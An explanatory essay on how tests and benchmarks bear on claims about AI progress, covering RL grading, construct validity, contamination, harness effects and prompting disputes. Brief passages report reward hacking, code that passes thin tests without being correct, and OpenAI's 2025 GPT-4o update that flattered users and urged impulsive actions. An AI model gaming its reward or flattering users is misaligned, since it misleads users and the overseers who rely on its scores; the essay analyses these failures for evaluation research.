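# What counts as evidence of progress in AI, and how testing limits claims about scaling

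## Scaling, tests, and three claims about their limits

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving systems by using more computation, data and training while changing the methods little. Since about 2020, developers have made large language models more capable mainly by scaling them. These models are programs that produce text piece by piece, and they now also write software and operate other programs. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that with more computation and data such systems get better at "all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board".

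That is a strong claim, and most of what people know about whether it is true comes from tests. Training itself also uses tests. This raises the questions of whether scaling can improve anything that nobody can test, and of what anyone can justifiably claim about progress where tests are poor or missing. An answer to one question settles less about the other than it may seem to.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

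Developers begin by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

The running score is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a single token it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed, and developers average this over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/256 gives a loss of eight. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern gives example losses in bits per character. Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits. Knowing only how common each letter and the space are lowers it to around 5, and at about 2 bits the model's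 sentences start to make sense.

Nobody has to write an exam to measure loss, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. Nobody has to choose the tasks either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that it was easy to decide what to pretrain on, because the answer was everything. Loss is therefore a kind of test, but it measures prediction rather than performance at any particular job.

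In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts problems, something grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to a good grade more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed account of this process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its R1-Zero model is an especially clean example because DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning after pretraining.

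For each question the model produced 16 attempts. On a mathematics problem, it had to put the final answer in a set place so that a simple program could compare it with the known answer. On a programming problem, software ran the code against prepared test cases. There was also a small reward for proper formatting, which is left out of the arithmetic here. The algorithm took each attempt's reward, subtracted the average of the 16 and divided by their standard deviation. If 4 attempts are right and score 1, while 12 are wrong and score 0, each right attempt ends up at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the 4 right ones. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

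Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions and 512 graded attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are all numbers. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that automatic grading matters so much because human grading limits a model to as many attempts as the developer can pay people to mark, whereas the main limit with automatic grading is computing power.

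The grader can also be another model. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a grader on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a program that checks whether the tests pass "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can".

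### What developers and outsiders use tests for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and budget. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. Toner mentions the 88% that OpenAI's o3 model scored on ARC-AGI, a famously difficult set of puzzles. OpenAI let the model make 1,024 attempts at each problem and used an undisclosed method to pick the answer to submit, so the 88% does not show how well o3 did with a single attempt at each problem.

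Tests can supply the reward in training, help developers choose between versions, and inform outsiders, such as customers and governments, who see little besides the published results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT, shows all three uses. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses. OpenAI then tests a finished candidate with fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on sessions with experienced staff (which the company calls "vibe checks"), and a trial with a small number of real users. For big launches, it describes its safety testing in public documents called system cards.

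Developers make most choices between versions much earlier, using models they will never release. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 models on 30 benchmarks, describes a common procedure. Researchers train two small models on, say, different collections of text, see which scores higher, and predict that two large models would rank in the same order. The prediction is only as reliable as the benchmark. Small models do no better than chance on mathematics and code, so the developers of the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) looked for substitute measures that show improvement in smaller models, and dropped benchmarks too noisy to guide decisions. If a change helps only with something that none of the remaining measures detect, the developers have no score that supports keeping it.

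Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has automated this sort of choosing on a small scale. In his "autoresearch" set-up, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small model, trains the model for at most five minutes, and keeps or discards the edit based only on whether the measured result improves. Fortune (2026) reported that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, left it running overnight and got 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain.

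### The three claims

Someone who remarks that AI only gets better at what people can test might mean any of the following.

- The training claim: scaling improves a system only at tasks for which an automatic check exists.
- The selection claim: developers keep only those changes whose benefit their tests can show.
- The evidence claim: an assertion of progress is justified only as far as something has tested it.

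The training claim is about what training methods can do, and it goes further than a similar claim by Karpathy. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy argues that a neural network can learn to do a verifiable task extremely well, provided that the system can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. His argument doesn't cover tasks that fail this condition. The "only" in the training claim therefore needs a further argument, roughly that without a check, extra computation has no target to improve towards.

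Two tasks help distinguish the claims. Programmers write unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check its output, so "make this code pass its unit tests" is a task with an automatic check. "Write a good novel" is the usual example of a task without a reliable one. Amodei used it in *We are near the end of the exponential* when he described his remaining long-run uncertainty to Patel.

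Suppose a developer trains a much bigger model on much more text, and in reinforcement learning rewards it only for code that passes unit tests. Suppose the novels it writes get better anyway, perhaps because the extra text included good fiction, or because practice at planning long programs also helps with long plots. Then the training claim is false. The selection claim may still be true of this developer, who released the model because its coding scores went up and would have rejected a version with better novels and slightly worse code. And if no competent reader has read any of the novels, the evidence claim implies that nobody is entitled to announce the improvement, even though it happened.

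The selection claim can also fail while the training claim holds. All it takes is a developer who keeps a change on a theoretical hunch, with no result to show for it. (If she keeps it because she read some output and liked it, whether the claim fails depends on whether her reading counts as a test.)

Suppose panels of readers had judged the fiction of ten earlier models and found that it improved in step with their coding scores. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern in the eleventh model's fiction before anyone reads it. A defender of the evidence claim can fairly reply that the panels were the test, and that the expectation is justified only as far as their results support it. But this reply makes the claim much milder than it first sounds. Its strength then depends largely on how long a chain of inference from a past test one is willing to accept.

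Amodei, whose company sells the systems in question, told Patel that current systems already show "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* is more reserved. It draws mostly on interviews with experts who think scaling could be enough, and it describes performance outside the verifiable domains as "lagging". Lagging performance is still not enough to support the training claim, since a system can lag and still improve.

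### Cheap checks and slow judgements

Whether a task is "testable" depends on which claim is at issue. A unit test may run in seconds and cost almost nothing, while the jury of a literary prize needs weeks and can read perhaps a few dozen books. The jury could still tell us something about whether this year's system writes better than last year's, so novels are testable for the evidence claim, but they are not testable for the training claim because nobody could run a jury 5.3 million times. AISI suggests this sort of slow test as a sign of progress, specifically officially judged wins in competitions that no program can grade, including certain essay prizes.

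Toner shows that a task's suitability for training depends on how easily answers can be checked, not on whether there is a single right answer. Writing a poem that meets a list of constraints has no single right answer, but it is a better candidate for training than predicting whether a given chemical reaction pathway will produce a given substance. Checking the poem against the constraints is easy, while checking the prediction takes a laboratory experiment, even though the chemistry question has a definite answer.

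The time a test takes to run limits its use in training, and that limit can change. Software engineering tasks come with automatic tests, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had therefore not used them extensively, and the model did not do hugely better than its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks. As part of the remedy, DeepSeek proposed running the evaluations alongside training so that training would not have to wait for them.

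Graders that are themselves models cause more problems for the training claim. A language model will grade a novel, or just about anything else, for little money. If any such grader counts as an automatic check, nearly every task has one and the training claim rules out nothing. The claim has content only if the grader must track real quality, and keep tracking it while training searches through millions of attempts for whatever scores highest. Some researchers are betting that this is feasible; *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, replaces exact checks with learned ones for instructions that have no single correct response. Toner treats it as an empirical question to be settled one type of problem at a time, which seems right.

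### Progress and the evidence for it

A system can improve without its scores showing it. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern found a leap in flexible and creative writing that he said was "largely missed by the standard NLP [natural language processing] benchmarks". He noticed it by using the model and reading what it wrote. Someone who looked only at the benchmark tables would have underestimated the model.

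Scores can also rise without any gain in ability. A common rule in reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. On a test of 100 four-choice questions, a model that knows 60 of the answers scores 60 if it leaves the rest blank and 70 on average if it guesses. Thin test cases can have the same effect in programming, where *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of solutions that pass the check without being correct. Sutskever suggested to Patel, without claiming to have shown it, that developers who want good numbers at release take inspiration from the benchmarks when they invent training tasks, which could help explain why models do so well on tests and disappoint in use.

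In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, worse despite good test results. The update had done well on fixed evaluations, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and within days the company began to withdraw it. By OpenAI's own account, nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy. The update had also added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same ratings, and a test that shares a bias with the reward is poorly suited to detecting the effects of that bias.

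This matters to forecasters because a dated forecast usually extends a measured series. AISI cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. That length was doubling about every seven months, and AISI extended the trend to forecast month-long tasks, at 50% reliability, by 2030. The forecast wait is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each takes, so any error in the measured rate shifts the date. METR has since measured a faster pace. If the length doubles every four months, the same number of doublings takes four-sevenths of the time. The forecast also covers only software tasks, and AISI lists how well the trend holds elsewhere among the things still to measure.

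## When a test score is evidence of a capability

A test result is evidence that a system has an ability if a system without the ability would have been less likely to produce that result. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the result if the system has the ability, divided by the probability of the result if it doesn't. If the ratio is 1, even a high score is not evidence of the ability.

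Suppose a system that can do a certain kind of algebra passes a test with probability 0.9, while a system that can't passes with probability 0.3 because some of the answers can be guessed. A pass is then three times as likely from a system with the ability as from one without it, so anyone who thought the odds were even beforehand should now put the probability of the ability at 75%. But if the answers had leaked into the training data, so that a system without the ability passed with probability 0.8, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.1, and a pass would raise that person's estimate from 50% to only 53%.

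Leaks also make the usual remedy of running more tests much less effective. If the tests are otherwise independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ten passes on clean tests give a combined ratio of 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. Ten passes on leaked tests give a combined ratio of about 3.2, only slightly more than the ratio of 3 from one pass on a clean test.

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) borrow names for these probabilities from educational testing. The slip probability is the chance that a test-taker with all the required skills fails anyway (0.1 in the example), and the guess probability is the chance that one without them passes by luck or a shortcut (0.3). The ratio for a pass is (1 − slip)/guess. It falls when leaked answers raise the guess probability, or when a badly built test raises the slip probability by marking good work wrong.

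Jo and Wilson argue that a score is an inference, and that people who read it as a direct measurement have already assumed some theory of what being capable means. The common assumption, mostly unstated, is that a score equals true ability plus random error that averages zero, so the errors cancel out over enough questions. They argue that AI systems violate this assumption because the systems' results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. A thousand questions written in one style can share a bias that averaging won't remove.

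### Construct validity

The ratio also depends on the ability in question. A high score on school word problems may be strong evidence that a system can solve such problems but weak evidence that it reasons well in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

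Support for it comes in several kinds. Suppose a benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to maintain software. Its content should cover the important parts of that job, so a test made up entirely of one-line bug fixes starts badly. Its results should agree with other tests of the same ability, and agree less with tests of something else, such as general knowledge. And its scores should predict outcomes: teams that use the higher-scoring system should get more usable work out of it. (Maintainers sometimes refuse code that passes every test, so this kind of support isn't automatic.)

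*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers supply any of this. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

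Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the other 84% a reader can't easily tell a real difference between two models from luck. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid, but that evidence could be fairly thin, since the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of similar benchmarks.

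These percentages are approximate. A single reviewer judged most papers, and when Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

The eight recommendations are mostly what a careful psychologist would ask for:

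- Define the ability.
- Measure it and nothing else.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks.
- Admit the limits of reused material.
- Prepare for leaks.
- Use statistics.
- Study the errors.
- Argue explicitly for validity.

The choice of questions affects what a test measures. The AIME mathematics contest, for example, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Studying a model's errors also helps show what a test measures. If the model fails mostly because it formats its answers wrongly, the test is partly a test of formatting.

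Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and judge it more favourably than the overall percentages might suggest, calling it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. Leaked questions have probably raised scores over time, since models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. GSM8K's creators also claim that it probes "logical reasoning", but the scores are weaker evidence of that than of the ability to solve "math problems".

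### What goes into a score

A score depends on more than the model and the harness. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) writes a score as Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε. Here θ is the model's underlying ability on the date of the test, h is the particular version of the benchmark, which turns ability into a score, p is the prompting or agent protocol, r is the computation budget, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is error. Costa doesn't try to estimate the equation, but it is useful as a checklist because a change in any term other than θ can change the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's results on one set of software repair tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

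A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. A system scores higher if it uses fewer moves relative to human players, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched.

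GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose what to record in its visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so spending doesn't explain the gap. Extra reasoning effort doesn't explain it either, because Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness.

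Astra scored 62.7% under the same bare conditions as other companies' models, and 99.9% with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. People who want to rank developers need the lower score, while those who want to know what a customer could get the system to do need the higher one.

People began confusing scores from different harnesses almost at once. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

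OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

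ARC Prize defends its bare harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions. That is a claim about what the test should measure, so the dispute is about construct validity, and better measurement alone won't settle it. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra a general intelligence on the basis of its 99.9% score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

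### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

The test conditions for ARC-AGI-3 were public, and anyone could argue about them. The faults in SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI coding for a long time, took longer to find.

The original benchmark, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and consists of a reported problem, the code as it stood at the time, and hidden unit tests. The model reads the report and changes the code. The changed code must pass the tests that failed until the project's own programmers fixed the problem, as well as those that already passed.

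Those programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is just as good. In one task, users had complained that a library ignored a certain option. The hidden test required a warning message in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see, so it could repair the fault correctly and still fail.

According to OpenAI, 93 software developers it paid in 2024 examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the benchmark's original authors then selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original set with the best open-source harness, and it scored 33.2% on the new one. Some of that gain may come from an easier mix of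 tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the original tests had been rejecting correct solutions and so understating the models' ability.

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description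 had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find more faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If none of those 82 could be passed without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without that knowledge would score about 84%. The leading models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models seemed to have information about the tasks from their training. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a system's training data, and it is hard to avoid here because the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software.

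To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns. Each could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Google's model needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away in its questions, so another model checked the strong cases for hints that revealed too much.

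Because a task like the one with "edit_only" has both faults, an excellent programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail it, while a mediocre one who has seen the fix may pass. A pass is therefore mainly evidence of having seen the fix.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged others to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. That may have been a motive, but the evidence OpenAI published also pointed to contamination in its own models.

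OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks, 731 of them in its public set. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's dashboard would track the new benchmark because it gave a clearer signal. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

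In SWE-Bench Pro, overly strict tests and descriptions that omit requirements make scores too low, while tests that check too little make scores too high by letting half-finished fixes through. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks fails 144, so at least 56 of its passes must be among the 200 tasks that the agents' review judged broken. Some of those passes may be sound, because a solution can happen to satisfy an unreasonable test. Nobody has shown whether the faults raise or lower scores overall.

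### Whether the faults void the evidence

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) think that cases like this one defeat the whole argument from test scores. They hold that a machine with general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They treat benchmarks as their opponents' main empirical reply, and point out that this reply depends entirely on the validity of the tests.

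A test score is weaker evidence of a capability if the model saw the test questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Questions can reach training data by many indirect routes, and a review of 55 studies found no detection method that was reliable in all conditions, so a reader can rarely rule contamination out. The link between score and ability also weakens when developers train on material that resembles the test, or try several private versions of a model and publish the best result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

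The last ground for doubting a score would apply even to a flawless test that had never leaked. A fixed benchmark samples one range of situations. A high score shows that a model does well in that range, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that it cannot show how the model will do when conditions change, as they constantly do in life.

Taken strictly, that last objection would also invalidate a driving test, which samples a few roads on one morning. People trust driving tests because they know a good deal about how human skill carries over from one road to another. The sceptic can fairly answer that nobody knows as much about language models, whose errors (as Jo and Wilson stress) don't behave like human errors. So the objection has some force, but it is a better reason to be cautious about extrapolating far from the test conditions than to discard the score. Further tests can examine whether ability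 carries over to new conditions.

Contamination that nobody can rule out weakens a result less than contamination that is known to have happened. If there is an even chance that the answers to the algebra test leaked, the probability that a system without the ability passes is 0.55, halfway between 0.3 (no leak) and 0.8 (a leak). The ratio for a pass is then about 1.6, so a pass is still weak evidence of the ability. It would be no evidence at all only if the test's faults brought the ratio down to 1.

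Landgrebe and Smith concede much of this. They write that a faulty benchmark can't establish that a capability is present, but that this doesn't show it is absent. They also accept that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. Their example is SWE-Bench Pro, where the score was roughly 23% at release, when comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. That example is now out of date, because the score on SWE-Bench Pro has risen to 80.3%. OpenAI had found leaks to be much rarer and milder on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix, which counts against a sceptic who could argue that the new scores rose for the same bad reasons as the old ones. The broken tasks make it hard to take the 80.3% at face value, but they give little reason to think that the whole rise from 23% was an illusion.

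Tests also have different faults, and we can infer little about one test from a fault in another. GSM8K has probably leaked but is still a fair test of school mathematics. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about memory settings, not leaked answers.

### Rankings that survive bad scores

A test can rank systems correctly even if every absolute score is wrong. For example, if every question is a bit too hard, all the scores drop but the order may stay the same. The best evidence that this happens comes from image recognition, where researchers have worried about Goodhart's law for longer.

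ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers tuned programs to do well on its test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) measured how well such programs did on new images.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing image classifiers on new test sets, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images and by 3% to 15% on a new version of CIFAR-10, another image benchmark.

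The programs' ranking hardly changed, though. Each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If the gains had come from tuning to the old images, they should have shrunk on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the programs generalized poorly to them.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses two newer image collections, LAIONet and ImageNot, that differ more from the original ImageNet. Accuracy again drops a lot on both, while the rankings of models hold. Six well-known learning methods that had each advanced the state of the art on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them on ImageNot. The rankings and gains carried over even though about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

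The comparison with language models is imperfect, since a model trained on much of the web may have read the test and its answers. Still, there is some direct evidence. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording benchmark questions changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their order. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven models on a programming task. The same two came top in all six programming-language ecosystems, while the order below them varied. *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. For most of its comparisons with two other collections, it set in advance how much agreement would count as success, and all of those comparisons met that standard.

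Rankings can change with the details of the test. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes one model beating another on hard questions but losing to it on easy ones, and rankings that changed between prompts with the same meaning. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers often revise their conclusions about which method is best when they change or widen the experiment. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored higher with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%) in the Standard harness, but slightly lower in the Provider Adapter harness.

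A ranking of systems is more reliable when the test's faults affect all the systems alike. Slightly harder photographs lower every image classifier's score. Leaked answers help only the models that trained on them, so contamination can distort the ranking as well as the scores. A ranking on SWE-bench Verified therefore deserves less trust than one on ImageNet.

Close rankings deserve little trust on any test. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly dropped a random half of its 899 test questions and ranked the top ten models again. The leader kept its place in 94% of the trials, and on average only two or three of the 45 possible pairs changed order. But even the full test could not reliably separate models less than about two percentage points apart. Resampling from the same pool measures only the error due to which questions were chosen, and any fault shared by the whole pool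 adds further error.

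## What a success proves and what a failure proves

Suppose someone asks an AI system to write a program that plays a newly invented card game by the rules. If the program works, the system almost certainly has the ability, because nobody writes a working program by luck. If it doesn't work, the system may lack the ability, but the request may also have been ambiguous or the budget may have run out too early.

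A success multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by (1 − slip)/guess, and a failure multiplies them by slip/(1 − guess). Suppose the guess probability is 0.001 and the slip probability is 0.9, because the first prompt tried fails to elicit the ability nine times in ten. Someone who starts at even odds should then put the probability that the model has the ability at 99% after a success, but only lower it to 47% after a failure.

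A failure can also be stronger evidence than a success. On a true-or-false question with a well-tested prompt, the guess probability is 0.5 and the slip probability might be 0.05. A right answer then raises the same person's confidence from 50% to 66%, while a wrong one lowers it to 9%.

In *GPT-3* (2020), an account of his experiments with the model, Gwern warned that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge "but not the absence". Sampling means generating text from the model, usually with some randomness in the choice of each token. He was asking whether any prompt works, and one bad prompt can't answer that. He compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a frightened child, because such a test is very easy to fail but hard to ace by accident.

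Critics sometimes tested the wrong system. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent sceptics, wanted to find questions that GPT-3 would fail, but they tested the questions on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a modified version of the model. Gwern reports that when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

### The dispute over nonsense questions

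In July 2020 Kevin Lacker, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on most ordinary questions, but it also answered that his foot had two eyes and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that the model wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense. He added that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically, but people who cited his post as proof of GPT-3's stupidity tended to leave this out.

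GPT-3 continues text, so if every earlier question in the prompt got a straight answer, it will most likely give the next one a straight answer too. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI therefore rewrote the opening of the prompt to describe an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject such questions.

Cammarata admitted that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of the prompt on new questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it had no way to answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is. It was about 4.8 times as likely to reject a nonsense question as a sensible one, which is decent evidence that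 it had some ability to tell them apart.

Sabeti also tried sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples in his prompt, and left these out of the 36. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including "How do you spackle a wall?" and "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" (He kept rephrasing after each rejection, which pushed the count up.)

Two years later, the LessWrong user rictic revived the idea in reply to Douglas Hofstadter, who had published nonsense exchanges with GPT-3 in *The Economist*. The new prompt, which Willison quotes in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, told the model to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had happened. Davis (2022) suspected that with this kind of prompt GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject meaningful questions if they were odd enough.

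Davis's test used a modified version of rictic's prompt, so it doesn't bear directly on Sabeti's counts. Davis added "I don't know" as a third permitted reply, because "yo be real" is also a natural response to a question nobody could be expected to answer, and he supplied three examples. GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets. It also replied "I don't know" to several easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that the model was doing better than chance on a very small sample, but was certainly not reliable.

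These results are compatible. Lacker showed how GPT-3 behaved with the default prompt, which is what an ordinary user would have seen. Cammarata and Sabeti showed that the model had information that separates much nonsense from sense, so Lacker's transcript did not prove that it was totally unable to tell them apart. Davis showed that a prompt which draws out this information can also make the model refuse questions it should answer. His explanation is less secure than his results, because in Sabeti's test GPT-3 gave a straight but wrong answer to whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox, which is not a run-of-the-mill question.

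A commenter on rictic's post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* raised a more basic objection, that the new prompts had changed the task. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning, a model starts with a very low probability that a question is nonsense, perhaps 1 in 10,000. A prompt that warns of nonsense might raise that to 1 in 3. To reach a probability of 80%, the model needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 in the first case but only 8 in the second. A simple cue, such as two words from unrelated subjects, might supply a ratio of 8. If this is right, the successes showed that GPT-3 could tell nonsense questions from sensible ones when warned, but Hofstadter wanted to know whether it would do so without a warning.

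### When a success misleads

The more prompts someone tries, the more likely it is that one will succeed by luck. A system that picks at random among four answers has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A prompt found by searching therefore needs a test on new questions, which is why Sabeti's counts are stronger evidence than Cammarata's first demonstration.

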